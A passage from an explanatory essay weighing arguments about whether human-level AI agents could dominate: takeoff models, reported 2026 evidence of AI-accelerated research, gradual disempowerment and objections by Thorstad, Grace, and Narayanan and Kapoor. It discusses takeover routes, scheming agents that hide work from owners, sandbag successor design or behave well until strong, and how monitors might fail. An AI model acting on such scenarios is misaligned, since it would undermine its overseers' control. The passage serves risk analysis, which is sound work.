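Progress accelerates in the first case. In the second, the agents have used up the eightfold gain by the eleventh doubling and are back at the old pace of one doubling every three months. But because they started so fast, they still make two and a half years of software progress in less than one year. So even when *r* is below 1, which rules out an explosion, progress can speed up temporarily.

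Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for *r* is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress at first accelerates. They start with 1.4, an estimate from research on computer vision. They double it because more efficient training also yields more capable models, and raise it to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. Then they lower it to 3 because their scenario has no growth in computing power for experiments, to 1.7 because researchers can't get easy gains from ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen over time. Several of these steps are guesses. Without the adjustment for improvements after training, the same calculation ends below 1, which means progress would slow down.

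They also assume that software has a ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above its level when the loop begins, and that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches that ceiling. Under their median guess, progress therefore speeds up at first and starts to slow after a few factors of ten of improvement.

Their main results compare the burst with the recent pace of AI progress, half of which they attribute to software and half to computing power. They give about a 60% chance that the loop fits at least three years of progress at that pace into one year, and about a 20% chance that it fits in at least ten. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months are about 40% and 10%. Six years of progress might, for example, turn 30,000 top-level experts thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million superintelligent researchers thinking at 120 times human speed.

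Davidson and Houlden call their estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation and trust the results to one significant figure at most. They model how effort has turned into efficiency in the past, not how AI would improve software. They also assume that nobody pauses for safety checks or legal review. Holding computing power fixed probably makes their estimate of the burst too small. Ignoring the easy gains that weaker systems will already have made makes it too large, although a variant that includes those systems gives a similar result. They are especially uncertain about how high the ceiling is.

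These results describe a moderate takeoff, which Bostrom thought might or might not let one project dominate. If a rival is six months behind and the leader moves at three times the recent pace, the leader gains eighteen months' worth of progress before the rival's own takeoff starts. That is half the distance between GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and OpenAI's later model o3. Such a lead is large but hardly guarantees world domination. At ten times the recent pace, the lead would be five years' worth of progress, and domination is easier to imagine. Rivals might also narrow the lead by stealing the leader's work.

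### Evidence from inside one company

Until recently the loop was only theoretical. Anthropic has begun to publish how much of its research AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

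Choosing what to do next is a harder test of a researcher than writing code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied AI's effect on the speed of AI progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's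 own index of benchmark scores, the estimate is 1.9 times, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

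The assessment changed forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Less than three months earlier, even under the most aggressive of their models, the chance of that happening by November 2026 was less than 4%. The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of that before 2029. They also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

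These dates come from several methods. Extending the recent trend in research judgment in a straight line gives the end of 2027 at the latest, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 if it must match METR's figure, but later dates if it must also match the much smaller acceleration of May 2026.

The agreement between forecasters counts for less than it seems to because they share an input. METR's assessment was the largest single influence on the AI Futures Project. It is also the basis of Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), which finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR, though not on this assessment, and thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. The AI Futures Project has also overestimated the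 pace of progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

We can't infer the value of *r* from any of this evidence. Progress at Anthropic has sped up while AI has been taking over a growing share of the work and the company could still add staff and computing power. Handing tasks to AI stops adding speed once AI does all of them, and whether the pace keeps rising after that depends on *r*. A doubled pace in 2026 is consistent with either a later explosion or a one-off jump followed by a slowdown.

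### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad wrote before any of these measurements, and he argued against a stronger claim than Davidson and Houlden's. The "singularity hypothesis", as he defines it, holds that self-improving AI systems will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate, for long enough to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

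People have wrongly projected growth of this kind before. A 1960 model fitted the accelerating growth of world population and projected an infinite number of people by 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is a little over eight billion. Thorstad concludes that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders offer little. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with one comparison, between what Alan Turing could design and what an average person could. To support falling recalcitrance, Bostrom treats the steady doubling of chip capacity as the product of roughly constant effort, but that effort rose enormously.

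Thorstad's most substantial objection is that good ideas become harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The research effort needed to double the capacity of chips rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

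Thorstad is right that each improvement is harder than the last, but that doesn't settle whether progress would slow. Davidson and Houlden's model includes the same pattern, and *r* can still be above 1. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so by this rough measure *r* was around 5. This means that progress would have accelerated if chips had done the research, even though chips are Thorstad's best example of declining research productivity.

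That reply is open to another of his objections, that a computer with 33 million times as many transistors isn't 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This is a serious problem for Chalmers and Bostrom, whose arguments require intelligence itself to multiply. It is less serious for Davidson and Houlden, who measure an improvement by how many extra copies would be equally useful. But they still have to guess how many copies a given gain in ability is worth, and a generous guess would raise *r*.

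Thorstad's point about bottlenecks follows from arithmetic. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But a process limited to a tenfold speedup could still easily double its speed, so the evidence from Anthropic can't rule out such a bottleneck. The bottleneck also wouldn't offer much safety, since a company that made ten years of progress in one year would be at the fast end of Davidson and Houlden's forecasts.

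Thorstad also expects physical limits to interfere, such as the cost of chip factories, the energy that circuits need and the size of atoms. These limits apply to hardware, so they do little to stop a burst of progress that comes from software alone. They would matter if software were already nearly as good as it can get, but nobody knows how close it is.

The objections work best against the claim Thorstad set out to refute, which is about minds as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. AI may need much less than that to become dominant. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Three to six years of progress, starting from systems that already match the best AI researchers, may be such a jump, and might be enough for AI to outwit everyone who tried to stop it.

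### If the human-level stage lasts

Some researchers accept that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous but think this view overlooks the period of human-level AI that could come first. They raised this objection in discussion of The Problem, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would lead to catastrophe. The critics argue that if AI systems spend several years at about the human level, superintelligence will arrive in a very different world. Everyone will have seen what AI can do, and developers will have had time to study whether their systems plot against them and to test remedies. Developers will also have a huge AI workforce to do safety research and guard systems they don't trust. One critic thought that a three-year window would cut the chance of a takeover to about a third of what it would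 otherwise be.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI expect such a period to offer little protection. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers can learn from failure only while their systems are too weak to kill everyone, and that their methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky has compared this to raising a dragon in a city. Its keepers can learn a good deal while it is small, but they must have drawn the right lessons by the time it can burn the city, however slowly it grew.

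Yudkowsky put rough numbers on the danger. In his example, two dozen things change between the weak systems and the strong ones. Careful developers notice twelve of them early, and imagine and test another six. The last six surprise them and a third of the safety methods fail, so everyone dies.

The critics don't accept the last step. If several independent monitors watch a system, one working monitor may be enough to catch it, so losing a third of the methods need not be fatal. If progress is gradual, the changes would probably also come a few at a time. And systems may start to plot long before they can win, just as a person is clever enough to betray an employer but not to overpower humanity. Developers would then catch some of these systems and learn from them.

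That last point is the strongest, but it holds only if the first view is wrong. If Karnofsky is right that human-level agents could defeat humanity through numbers and speed, then agents clever enough to plot may also be able to win once enough copies are running. The human-level stage is a safe period for experiments only if fast copies of a human-level mind are much weaker than a superintelligence.

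The human-level stage may also be short, if the forecasts of Davidson and Houlden or the AI Futures Project are roughly right. People could lengthen it by slowing AI development, which is why Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a much slower pace across the industry.

During that stage, the human-level agents would be designing their successors. If they are misaligned, they have some reason to hold back on this work, since a superintelligence might share neither their goals nor human ones. They could also try to give their successors their own goals, in work that people no longer follow closely. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align agents that do this research, and that using misaligned ones to build their successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position.

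## The view that control would be handed over without a fight

A third group of writers thinks AI agents could become dominant throughout society without an attack or a shared goal, through the ordinary incentive to use them. A company chooses to let agents design its next model because they work faster and cost less than people. Owners would hand over one task after another, usually for good reasons, until people decided very little and could no longer take the decisions back. This view therefore doesn't need the premises about common action and motive.

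### Decisions go to whoever decides better

In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, Grace, Young and Hart (2024) set out one version in five steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk):

1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore give them most of the decisions in which competence matters.
3. AI systems will often be able to take other decisions too, by manipulating the situation.
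4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
5. A future that humans don't control will be bad by human values.

An argument that AI agents would come to dominate without a plot can't use step 3, which comes close to a seizure of power. Step 5 addresses only whether dominance would be bad, so the argument has to rest on steps 1, 2 and 4.

Step 1 can apply to human-level agents even though they decide only about as well as a capable person. AI Impacts allows for superiority in cost or speed as well as in quality of thought, and these agents would be both cheap and fast. An owner who can get an equally good decision in a minute for a few cents has little reason to pay someone to spend a day on it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in 2014 when he wrote that people would find it increasingly difficult to control events directly once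 machines did nearly all productive work, including management and investment.

Step 4 is more doubtful, because control depends more on which decisions are handed over than on how many. A thermostat turns on the heating thousands of times a year, but the person who sets the temperature is still in charge. Anyone making the argument has to show that people would also lose control of the decisions that govern all the others.

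An analogy from Ajeya Cotra suggests how people could hand over control without a fight. In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, an orphaned eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no references to check and can't tell a good manager from a bad one. Some candidates are schemers, but the child could also lose control to a sycophant who only wants to be told the job is going well.

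Cotra had in mind AI that is far more capable than people. The owner of a human-level agent could understand any one of its decisions, given enough time. But if a million agents each make hundreds of decisions a day, the owner can check almost none of them, and is not much better able to oversee the agents than the child in Cotra's analogy.

### Events outrun human choice

The same authors give a second argument in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*:

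1. AI may bring very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change leaves people with less control, because they need time to make choices that aren't random.
3. Events could become so fast that people play almost no part in them.
4. If people aren't involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad for them.

They compare this to a car's stopping distance, which includes the distance the car travels before the driver reacts. At 108 kilometres an hour, or 30 metres a second, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 45 metres before braking, so even perfect brakes won't save someone standing 40 metres ahead.

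Society can slow or stop a harmful technology with off switches, recalls and bans, but first people have to notice the problem, understand it and agree on what to do. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit those gases in 1987. If the damage had built up ten times as fast, those thirteen years would have allowed as much of it as 130 years at the actual rate.

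AI Impacts distinguishes four kinds of speed. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace. Developers may produce new AI systems faster than people produced comparable technologies in the past. AI may invent other technologies, such as weapons, faster than people did. And society may change faster in response to new technology.

Fast human-level agents guarantee only that AI acts faster than the people it replaces. Whether development and invention also speed up depends on research feedback of the kind that Davidson and Houlden model, and the pace of social change also depends on how readily people adopt new things. The difference between fast agents and fast development matters because an owner who can slow down an agent still can't slow down everyone else's research. Carlsmith worries about faster AI development in particular. If little time passes between the first serious warnings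 and highly capable agents, researchers and governments will have little time to act on what they learned from the warnings.

One objection on the AI Impacts page is that the argument would justify alarm about a wide range of technologies, so it does little to identify the dangerous ones. Another is that deliberate steering may have little to do with whether civilisations survive. If so, people have less control to lose than the argument assumes, though the ozone agreement suggests they have some.

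### Institutions that no longer need people

Both arguments treat control as something people exercise by making decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, describes another source of human influence. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't work without human labour and thought. People easily overlook this dependence because nobody has lived in a society without it. As AI takes over the work, these institutions depend less on people, whose votes and purchases may lose much of their influence too.

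The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that for this to happen, the agents only have to do well at the jobs people give them. They need not be misaligned, disobey anyone, revolt or collude.

In the economy, companies replace workers, and later managers, with AI. People who live from wages then have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a possible end point in which corporations could sustain and expand an economy entirely without humans, and humanity would lose the leverage it gets from trade. People may also forget how to do the work. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes people giving up one function after another for convenience until they no longer understand how their civilisation works and depend on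 AI completely. By then, it would be very hard to take those functions back.

In culture, AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, and some people turn to them for company. People have always influenced which ideas survive by choosing what to repeat and teach. If AI systems do much of the writing and choosing, ideas could spread because they exploit human weaknesses. This is the least direct of the three routes to dominance, but it could leave people less willing or able to defend their interests in politics and at work.

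The state changes as its income and its staff change. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits needs taxpayers' goodwill less. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because they needed them. Once AI does everything more cheaply, he expects citizens to become a burden, with activism as their only remaining way to influence the state. Democracies that respect citizens' rights may then be at a disadvantage against governments that don't. Mowshowitz thinks taxes matter less than the paper suggests. He puts more weight on people's ability to strike or rebel, which he expects to fade.

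History only partly supports the idea that states look after their citizens because they need them. States also look after people who will never be able to support themselves, such as those with severe disabilities, and Norway stayed democratic after it grew rich from oil. But in these cases most adults still worked, and the state still relied on them as officials, police and soldiers. No modern state has been able to do without almost all of its citizens, so we don't know how long laws and habits of fairness would last if one could.

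People might notice the trend and try to use one institution to protect another, for example by having the state tax AI and protect jobs. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to spend part of their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion, which would make them richer. Although the process is called gradual, it could also be quick. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that it could take five to ten years, and thinks the point of no return could come sooner.

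### The cost of a human in every decision

An example shows why owners would remove people from decisions even if they would rather keep them. Suppose a shipping company gets 600 quote requests a day. Its agents and its rivals' agents can prepare a quote in two minutes, and customers often take the first good offer. The company requires a manager to approve each quote, which takes ten minutes if the manager reads the file properly. One manager can approve 48 quotes in an eight-hour day, so the company needs 13 managers, and requests that arrive at night must wait until morning. If quotes become so easy to get that customers ask for ten times as many, the company would need 125 managers.

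The company could instead give managers 30 seconds for each quote. One person could then approve 960 a day, but couldn't check much. Even careful managers might not improve the quotes, since the agents are about as good at pricing as they are. If the company wants a second opinion, another agent can provide one in seconds. A company that lets its agents send the quotes directly saves wages and wins customers, and its rivals are under pressure to do the same.

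Mowshowitz doubts that a law requiring human approval would achieve much. The managers would know that they were slowing things down, that they didn't understand what was happening, and that they might lose their jobs if they argued with the AI.

However, the managers have lost control of only the individual quotes. They can still set a minimum price, refuse certain cargoes and review the results every week, and none of this takes longer when there are more quotes. Competition would push them out of these decisions only if strategy also had to change very quickly. If the whole business ran 50 times as fast, a board that now meets once a quarter would have to meet every two days. But ships and ports won't speed up that much, so people could probably keep setting a shipping company's strategy.

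A defence ministry is less able to wait. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that AI can sift battlefield data faster than officers can, which tempts commanders to rely on its judgments, though the report still calls human oversight of key decisions crucial. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a country that turns down better military AI may look irresponsible, and human oversight of complex operations becomes less practical as AI gains more control.

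Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez that militaries don't necessarily want to remove people from decisions, but that competition pushes them to. Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, raised the possibility that rivals' machines might make bad decisions but make them faster. If speed can make up for bad decisions, AI could replace officers before its judgment is as good as theirs. Some Chinese scholars use the term "battlefield singularity" for the point at which war becomes too fast for human control. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he thought reaching it might take several decades.

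Cotra uses the term "obsolescence regime" for a world in which such pressures have prevailed everywhere. In this world, people who refuse to rely on AI can't compete. Companies with human chief executives lose to companies run by AI, and armies with human generals lose wars. In *What we're doing here*, the first post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a possible future in which AI makes "all the most important decisions". Those decisions go well beyond freight quotes, and the main objections concern whether people would ever delegate that much.

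### Would people give up the decisions that matter?

The one counterargument that AI Impacts lists against loss of control through inferiority is that people already use software that far outperforms them without being ruled by it. A navigation app, for example, chooses the route to a destination the driver has picked. Human-level agents could also do the driver's job of picking the destination, but that doesn't mean anyone will give them the job. Rich people with excellent advisers usually still decide what their money is for.

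The economist Tyler Cowen objected to *Gradual Disempowerment* on similar grounds. Mowshowitz reads him as assuming that people will own every AI system and therefore control it. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will set up their systems to act independently because that is more efficient, and that owners who refuse will lose to those who don't.

This reply assumes that keeping humans in charge puts a company at a large competitive disadvantage, but it need not. Imagine two companies with equally good agents. One tells its agents to make the company as powerful as possible. The other gives the same order but adds that its managers must have the final say over what the company does with its power. If the agents reliably obey, those at the second company can use nearly all the same tactics and still defer to the managers at the end, so the second company gives up very little competitive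 advantage.

It is hard to know whether the agents will obey. Testing them thoroughly takes time and money, so a company that skips the tests may get ahead. The view therefore depends more on alignment than its supporters suggest. If people can verify quickly and cheaply that agents are obedient, owners can delegate almost everything and still make the important decisions themselves. Otherwise, the owners who delegate the most without checking gain a competitive advantage.

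People can be quick to delegate work to AI when they benefit from it, as they have been with research at Anthropic. But Claude did that research under human supervision, so we can't tell from its growing share of the work whether people would also let AI choose the goals.

AI would also help detect and repair problems faster, which AI Impacts lists as an objection to the argument from speed. Many modern cars brake automatically when the driver is too slow, and agents could similarly monitor other agents and step in within seconds. This would make fast AI safer, but it would preserve human control only if the automatic response were to stop and wait for people. If the monitoring agents fixed each problem and carried on, people might be safe without being in control.

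Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down. He says they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, even though people's reactions have always influenced how new technologies turned out. He is probably right that people would resist such a large loss of income and status. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and they doubt that this would succeed. Protest in one country can also leave it behind its rivals, so a handover could still happen despite considerable conflict.

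### Rule by AI or by its owners

Much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen while humans remain in charge. If workers and voters lose their influence to the people who own AI, the result is an oligarchy rather than dominance by AI. Carvalho (2025) complains in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed such political and economic dangers.

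An oligarchy turns into dominance by AI agents only if the owners also lose control, which depends largely on competition. Owners with strong rivals have to let agents decide quickly or fall behind, but without rivals an owner can take time over decisions and overrule the agents at will. So if one company or government controlled nearly all the AI, humans would be more likely to keep control, though very few of them would have it.

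*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on human irrelevance, proposes putting AI in the hands of ordinary people, aligning it to individual users and tying institutions more closely to human needs. That would make an oligarchy less likely. But it would also increase the number of competitors, and Mowshowitz fears that the resulting competition would force people to give up control. Spreading AI widely is therefore safer if its owners can also agree on limits.

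Even if fierce competition keeps any one owner from taking back control alone, owners might still be able to do it together. Fishing crews that are emptying a sea are in a similar position, because a crew that stops on its own only leaves more fish for the others, while a treaty can stop them all. As long as the owners of AI could make and carry out such an agreement, their loss of control is reversible, so it isn't yet dominance. It becomes dominance when people lose either the skills to run things themselves or the means to stop the agents.

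## The view that power comes from societies, not from quick minds

The views described so far all assume that fast, numerous agents would have a large advantage in research, business and strategy. Some writers doubt this because they think people are powerful mainly through belonging to societies that have built up knowledge, tools and institutions, and that one quick mind adds very little to these. If they are right, many quick minds could do useful work without gaining much power, and premise 2 would be false.

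Katja Grace makes the most detailed case for this view in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She was writing about systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, but most of her doubts apply at least as strongly to agents that only match a capable person. Grace also co-wrote the two AI Impacts arguments about loss of control. She still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

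### The Stone Age genius

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in the United States today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Much of Bob's power comes from intelligence, but mostly that of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob also benefits from better coordination through banks and instant messages, while Alice has at best an occasional meeting of several tribes. Geniuses today also live much like everyone else. Grace concludes that human-level intelligence on its own achieves almost nothing, perhaps "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

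Unlike Alice, an AI agent can learn from the internet. But people also inherit things that nobody has written down. They pick up habits from colleagues, and the owner of a factory can use its designers' work without understanding it. A person's power also depends on having a job, being a citizen or holding office. Agents would have only the opportunities that people allowed them, unless they took more.

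Grace thinks that people who expect a slightly superhuman system to invent superior weapons are confusing what a person can do with what a society can do. Someone twice as clever as everyone else could buy more of what society produces, but they would be buying the same phones and medicines. It took a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, even though John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, worked on it.

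This is a strong objection to stories in which one clever machine outwits the world, but a much weaker one to a population like Karnofsky's. A society's advantage over a single mind comes largely from numbers, and the agents would have numbers too. The Manhattan Project's hundred thousand people, working for three years, put in 300,000 years of labour. A million human-level agents, each working four times a full-time employee's hours, would put in the same amount in under four weeks. They wouldn't have built a bomb by then, because many of the project's workers were building and running enormous plants.

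Grace allows that a set of AI systems could make great progress if together they were more capable than a large number of people. She also guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing stored knowledge and at coordinating, which she considers the main sources of human power. She treats the total amount of new mental labour as an open empirical question. She thinks AI systems probably couldn't take over the world if all of them together were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations.

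Grace's point about access still holds for a large population. A million agents can't use a laboratory or a power station unless someone lets them in or they break in. Her point about who benefits from their work also holds, at least at first. If agents work for companies, their inventions become available to everyone else, and the income goes to the agents' owners. She sees no more reason for AI systems to build a private stock of technology than for a household to do so today. Agents that were already trying to gain power would have a reason, but they would have to hide the work from the owners of their machines.

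A large population also doesn't guarantee power. In the 1860s Britain had about 30 million people and ruled roughly 200 million in India. Britain had better weapons and organisation, and it exploited divisions among Indians. A large population of agents would likewise need equipment and organisation before its size gave it much power.

### The comparison with other species

The formal argument from 2024 relied on a comparison with other mammals. This comparison, known as the second species argument, often appears in introductions to AI risk. Grace thinks it is wrong about the cause of human dominance, because humans without their culture are much like other animals. Clever species also don't generally rule less clever ones, as with elephants and gnats.

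The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison for similar reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can rank species on a single scale of intelligence. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply, argues that size has several dimensions too, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. That is a fair answer when the gap is enormous, but there is no such gap between people and human-level agents.

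If Grace is right about why humans got ahead, a large population of agents is more worrying. On her account, humans left chimpanzees behind by sharing discoveries and keeping them, so a society's power depends on how many minds contribute and how well they pass on what they learn. A model could have very many copies, and each could read what any other had written down. But the agents would start with the same culture as people, so this reasoning gives grounds to expect a second society about as strong as the human one, not one as far ahead of humans as humans are of chimpanzees.

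Grace finds only a weak link between intelligence and power among people, too. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly smarter than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Grace argues that human abilities vary widely, against the objection that people are too alike for the effect of intelligence to show. In chess, for example, computers took from the 1950s to 1997 to get from amateur to world-champion level.

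Her evidence is about the effects of being cleverer, but human-level agents are no cleverer than people. A closer comparison would be a person who could do fifty years of thinking in one year, or work in a million places at once. No such person has existed, so we can't tell from salaries how much power these advantages would bring.

### Humans with AI tools

Grace thinks agents would have a much smaller lead over humans who have AI tools of their own, which is also the comparison in premise 5. In her example, an art-making agent would be much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person using the image generators of late 2022. If people keep getting each new AI ability as a tool, agents may never gain an overwhelming lead.

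Grace lists some advantages that agents might keep. Developers may be unable to create an equivalent tool without creating an agent. An agent can keep the final goal in view at every step, and it can use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can use a tool. She thinks this last advantage matters mainly in small, quick tasks. Someone good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision can take the time to find a calculator.

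Since 2022, many of the tools have become agents. Programmers now hand whole jobs to them, so the comparison is increasingly between agents that a person directs and agents that nobody directs. People directing agents will keep up with undirected ones only if they contribute enough to make up for the delay they add. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a chess player working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. They think few real tasks are like chess, because very fast thinking rarely matters. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and keep control of the whole.

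In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan describes a race between people who use AI and AI systems acting alone. He thinks people can make sure they win it. This is plausible for large, slow decisions, such as whether to build a dam. But if agents work fifty times as fast as people, an opponent's agents can do fifty hours' worth of human work during an hour of human review. Grace herself expects agents to have a substantial advantage in strategic situations that change quickly, which could include cyberattacks and wars.

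Distrust is another handicap for AI systems. An employer loses something if a system's goals are slightly wrong, and takes a risk if the goals are right but nobody can verify them. Grace expects that employers will often choose a person with tools who can do the job nearly as well.

The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In a September 2025 guide to their position, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that similar figures can include harmless uses such as transcribing dictated notes. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. So doctors then seem to have been cautious about the riskier uses. But such caution offers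 little protection against agents that behave well until they are strong, because their good behaviour would earn people's trust.

### How much room there is above human performance

AI can't greatly surpass people at a task that people already do almost perfectly. Nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, and Grace suggests that forks may already be 95% as good as they can be. Other tasks are too hard for extra ability to help much. Weather is chaotic, so AI probably can't forecast it much further ahead than people can.

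Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people who use simple software at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. The best person in a village is usually worse than the best in a city, who is worse than the best in the world, and forecasting methods have improved greatly since the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that human performance can rise and say AI will help raise it.

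This dispute matters more for superintelligence than for human-level agents, which don't have to outperform the best people at anything. Grace's own list of tasks with plenty of room for improvement includes those where thinking is the bottleneck and working twice as fast is twice as good. It also includes contests, in which an agent only has to be better than its opponent. A struggle for power is a contest. Grace imagines superb AI prosecutors facing equally superb AI defence lawyers, so that nothing changes, but this example assumes that both sides have equally good AI.

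The prediction about persuasion is also narrower than it sounds, because it covers only persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to experiments in which people lose nothing by agreeing, or give up only a £20 bonus that goes to charity. An agent looking for human allies could often pay them, so that helping it would serve their interests.

Grace mentions an exception to her rule that societies outperform individuals. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but none can solve a ten, humanity can't solve a ten either. The first AI to solve one would surpass all of human society at that task, even if it were only slightly better than the best mathematician. Something like this has now happened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture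 about prime numbers open since 1859. The proof has been checked by computer.

The proof shows that AI can help achieve what generations of mathematicians, even with a huge stock of shared knowledge, could not. It is weaker evidence about power for two reasons. A mathematician was involved, so the proof is also an example of what a person can do with AI. And proving a theorem doesn't require factories, permits or allies.

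### The argument about corporations

Grace also applies the usual argument for AI risk to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals that people would want. One that cared only about revenue might serve its owners well until it had enough influence to harm society openly. Corporations can also do things far beyond any individual's abilities, and they seek power. The argument therefore implies that they will soon take control of the future. They do cause serious problems, but few people think they will destroy humanity. Grace concludes that anyone who believes AI is different must explain the difference and include it in the argument.

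One difference she considers is that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them. Employees can refuse orders, resign or talk to journalists, and they have to live in the society their employer affects. But the East India Company also consisted of people, and it ruled much of India with its own army until the British government took over in 1858. Its directors and shareholders had little reason to protect the people it ruled. A company staffed by AI agents would lack even this limited restraint, unless the agents had been trained to refuse harmful orders.

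Corporations also can't copy themselves. A company that wants to double its staff must find, hire and train as many people as it already employs, and the new people bring their own loyalties. Copying an agent avoids all of this. The difference is large, but it doesn't make any one company unbeatable, because its rivals can copy their agents too.

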